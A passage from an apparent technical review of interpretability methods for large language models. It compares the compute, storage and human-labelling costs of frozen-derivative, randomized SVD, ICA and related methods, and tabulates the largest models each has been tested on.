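Golden's frozen derivative needs no upfront computation, but an analyst has to recompute it for every prompt. For 8 tokens, Golden reports that this takes about 10 seconds on Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds on Qwen 3 14B, which ran on a larger GPU. At 10 seconds each, about 2,800 prompts would take as long as the whole SAE training run in *ScopeSAE*, though this comparison is rough because the models and GPUs differ. Once trained, an SAE can describe each further prompt with almost no computation.

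Storage also grows quickly. For Llama 3.2 3B, the method produces a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix for each token, whereas an ordinary activation has 3,072 numbers. At 32-bit precision, each matrix takes up 38 megabytes, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens requires 38 gigabytes.

Golden avoids writing the matrix out by using Lanczos iteration, which finds the strongest singular vectors by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the matrix and its transpose. On Gemma 3 4B, this gave the top 16 singular vectors per token for prompts of up to 100 tokens. The longest prompt tested on an 80-gigabyte GPU had just over 400 tokens, with only one singular vector per token, so the method cannot yet handle long documents.

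An earlier version of the paper also included Llama 3.3 70B, with its weights compressed to 4 bits. The resulting matrices describe the compressed model, which may not behave exactly like the original. Golden found a much larger relative error at 16-bit precision, about one in a thousand.

### A faster SVD brings back the seed

An analyst who needs only the strongest directions can use a randomised SVD. To find the top 20 directions of $W$, the program:

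1. multiplies $W$ by a random matrix with a few extra columns, say 30 in total;
2. makes the 30 resulting columns perpendicular, which gives a matrix $Q$;
3. takes the SVD of $Q^TW$, which has only 30 rows, and multiplies its output directions by $Q$.

For the large Llama matrix, the two big multiplications take about $5 \times 10^{10}$ operations, nearly 3,000 times fewer than a full SVD with $c = 10$.

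The random matrix depends on a seed, so two runs can differ. This is a milder problem than with an SAE, because every seed approximates the same answer. Extra rounds of multiplication by $W$ and $W^T$ bring the runs closer together. Each round shrinks a weaker direction relative to a stronger one by the square of the ratio of their strengths. If the strongest direction beyond the 30 is half as strong as the 20th, five rounds shrink it about a thousandfold relative to the 20th, but if it is 90% as strong, the same reduction takes 33 rounds.

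A full SVD of the weights is practical even at 405 billion parameters, so auditors have little reason to use randomized SVD, whose results depend on a random seed. Randomized SVD is more useful for quick exploration, or when there are too many matrices to factor completely.

### Labelling the parts

Of the resources these methods need, human time may be the hardest to reduce. If testing and revising a label takes ten minutes, labeling Liu and Han's 150 ICA components would have taken 25 hours. A complete ICA of every layer in Llama 3.1 405B would have about 2 million components. Labeling them at the same rate would take roughly 170 years of full-time work, and labeling the 30 million latents in *Gemma Scope* would take 2,500 years.

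Methods that produce fewer parts leave less to label, but the number of parts still grows with width and depth. McDougall and colleagues generate explanations automatically, so labelling requires computation rather than human effort, but Heap and colleagues' results for random networks are a reason not to rely on automatic explanations alone. Having people label only the parts that matter for a particular question is more practical.

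### Which methods have anyone tested on large models?

A method can be computationally feasible on a large model without revealing anything useful about it. This table lists the largest language model in each main study and what the researchers did with it.

| Method | Largest model | Evidence from that model |
|---|---|---|
| SVD of attention heads and MLPs (Ahmad and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small | Masking directions on three tasks |
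| Bilinear MLPs (Pearce and colleagues) | 335 million parameters | Predicting SAE latents from two eigenvectors |
| ICA (Liu and Han) | About 2 billion parameters | Human labels; benchmarks |
| Tiled SVD (Manvi and Tajreen) | Gemma-2-2B | Weak causal tests |
| SNMF (Shafran and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Concept detection; steering |
| Exemplar partitioning (Rumbelow) | Gemma-2-9B-it | Finding secret words |
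| Frozen derivative (Golden) | Llama 3.3 70B, 4-bit | Reconstruction and decoded directions for one prompt |
| ITDA (Leask and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 405B | A dictionary; three chosen latents from the 70B model |

The two methods that have been applied to the largest models have the least evidence of usefulness there. The SVD of weights has better evidence, but from smaller models. Computing it would be feasible on a model thousands of times larger than GPT-2 Small, but repeating Ahmad and colleagues' masking experiment would also require running that model many times to train the masks. A smaller test would be to build ICA and ITDA dictionaries for one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model and measure sparse probing performance on a few concepts, with random directions as a control.
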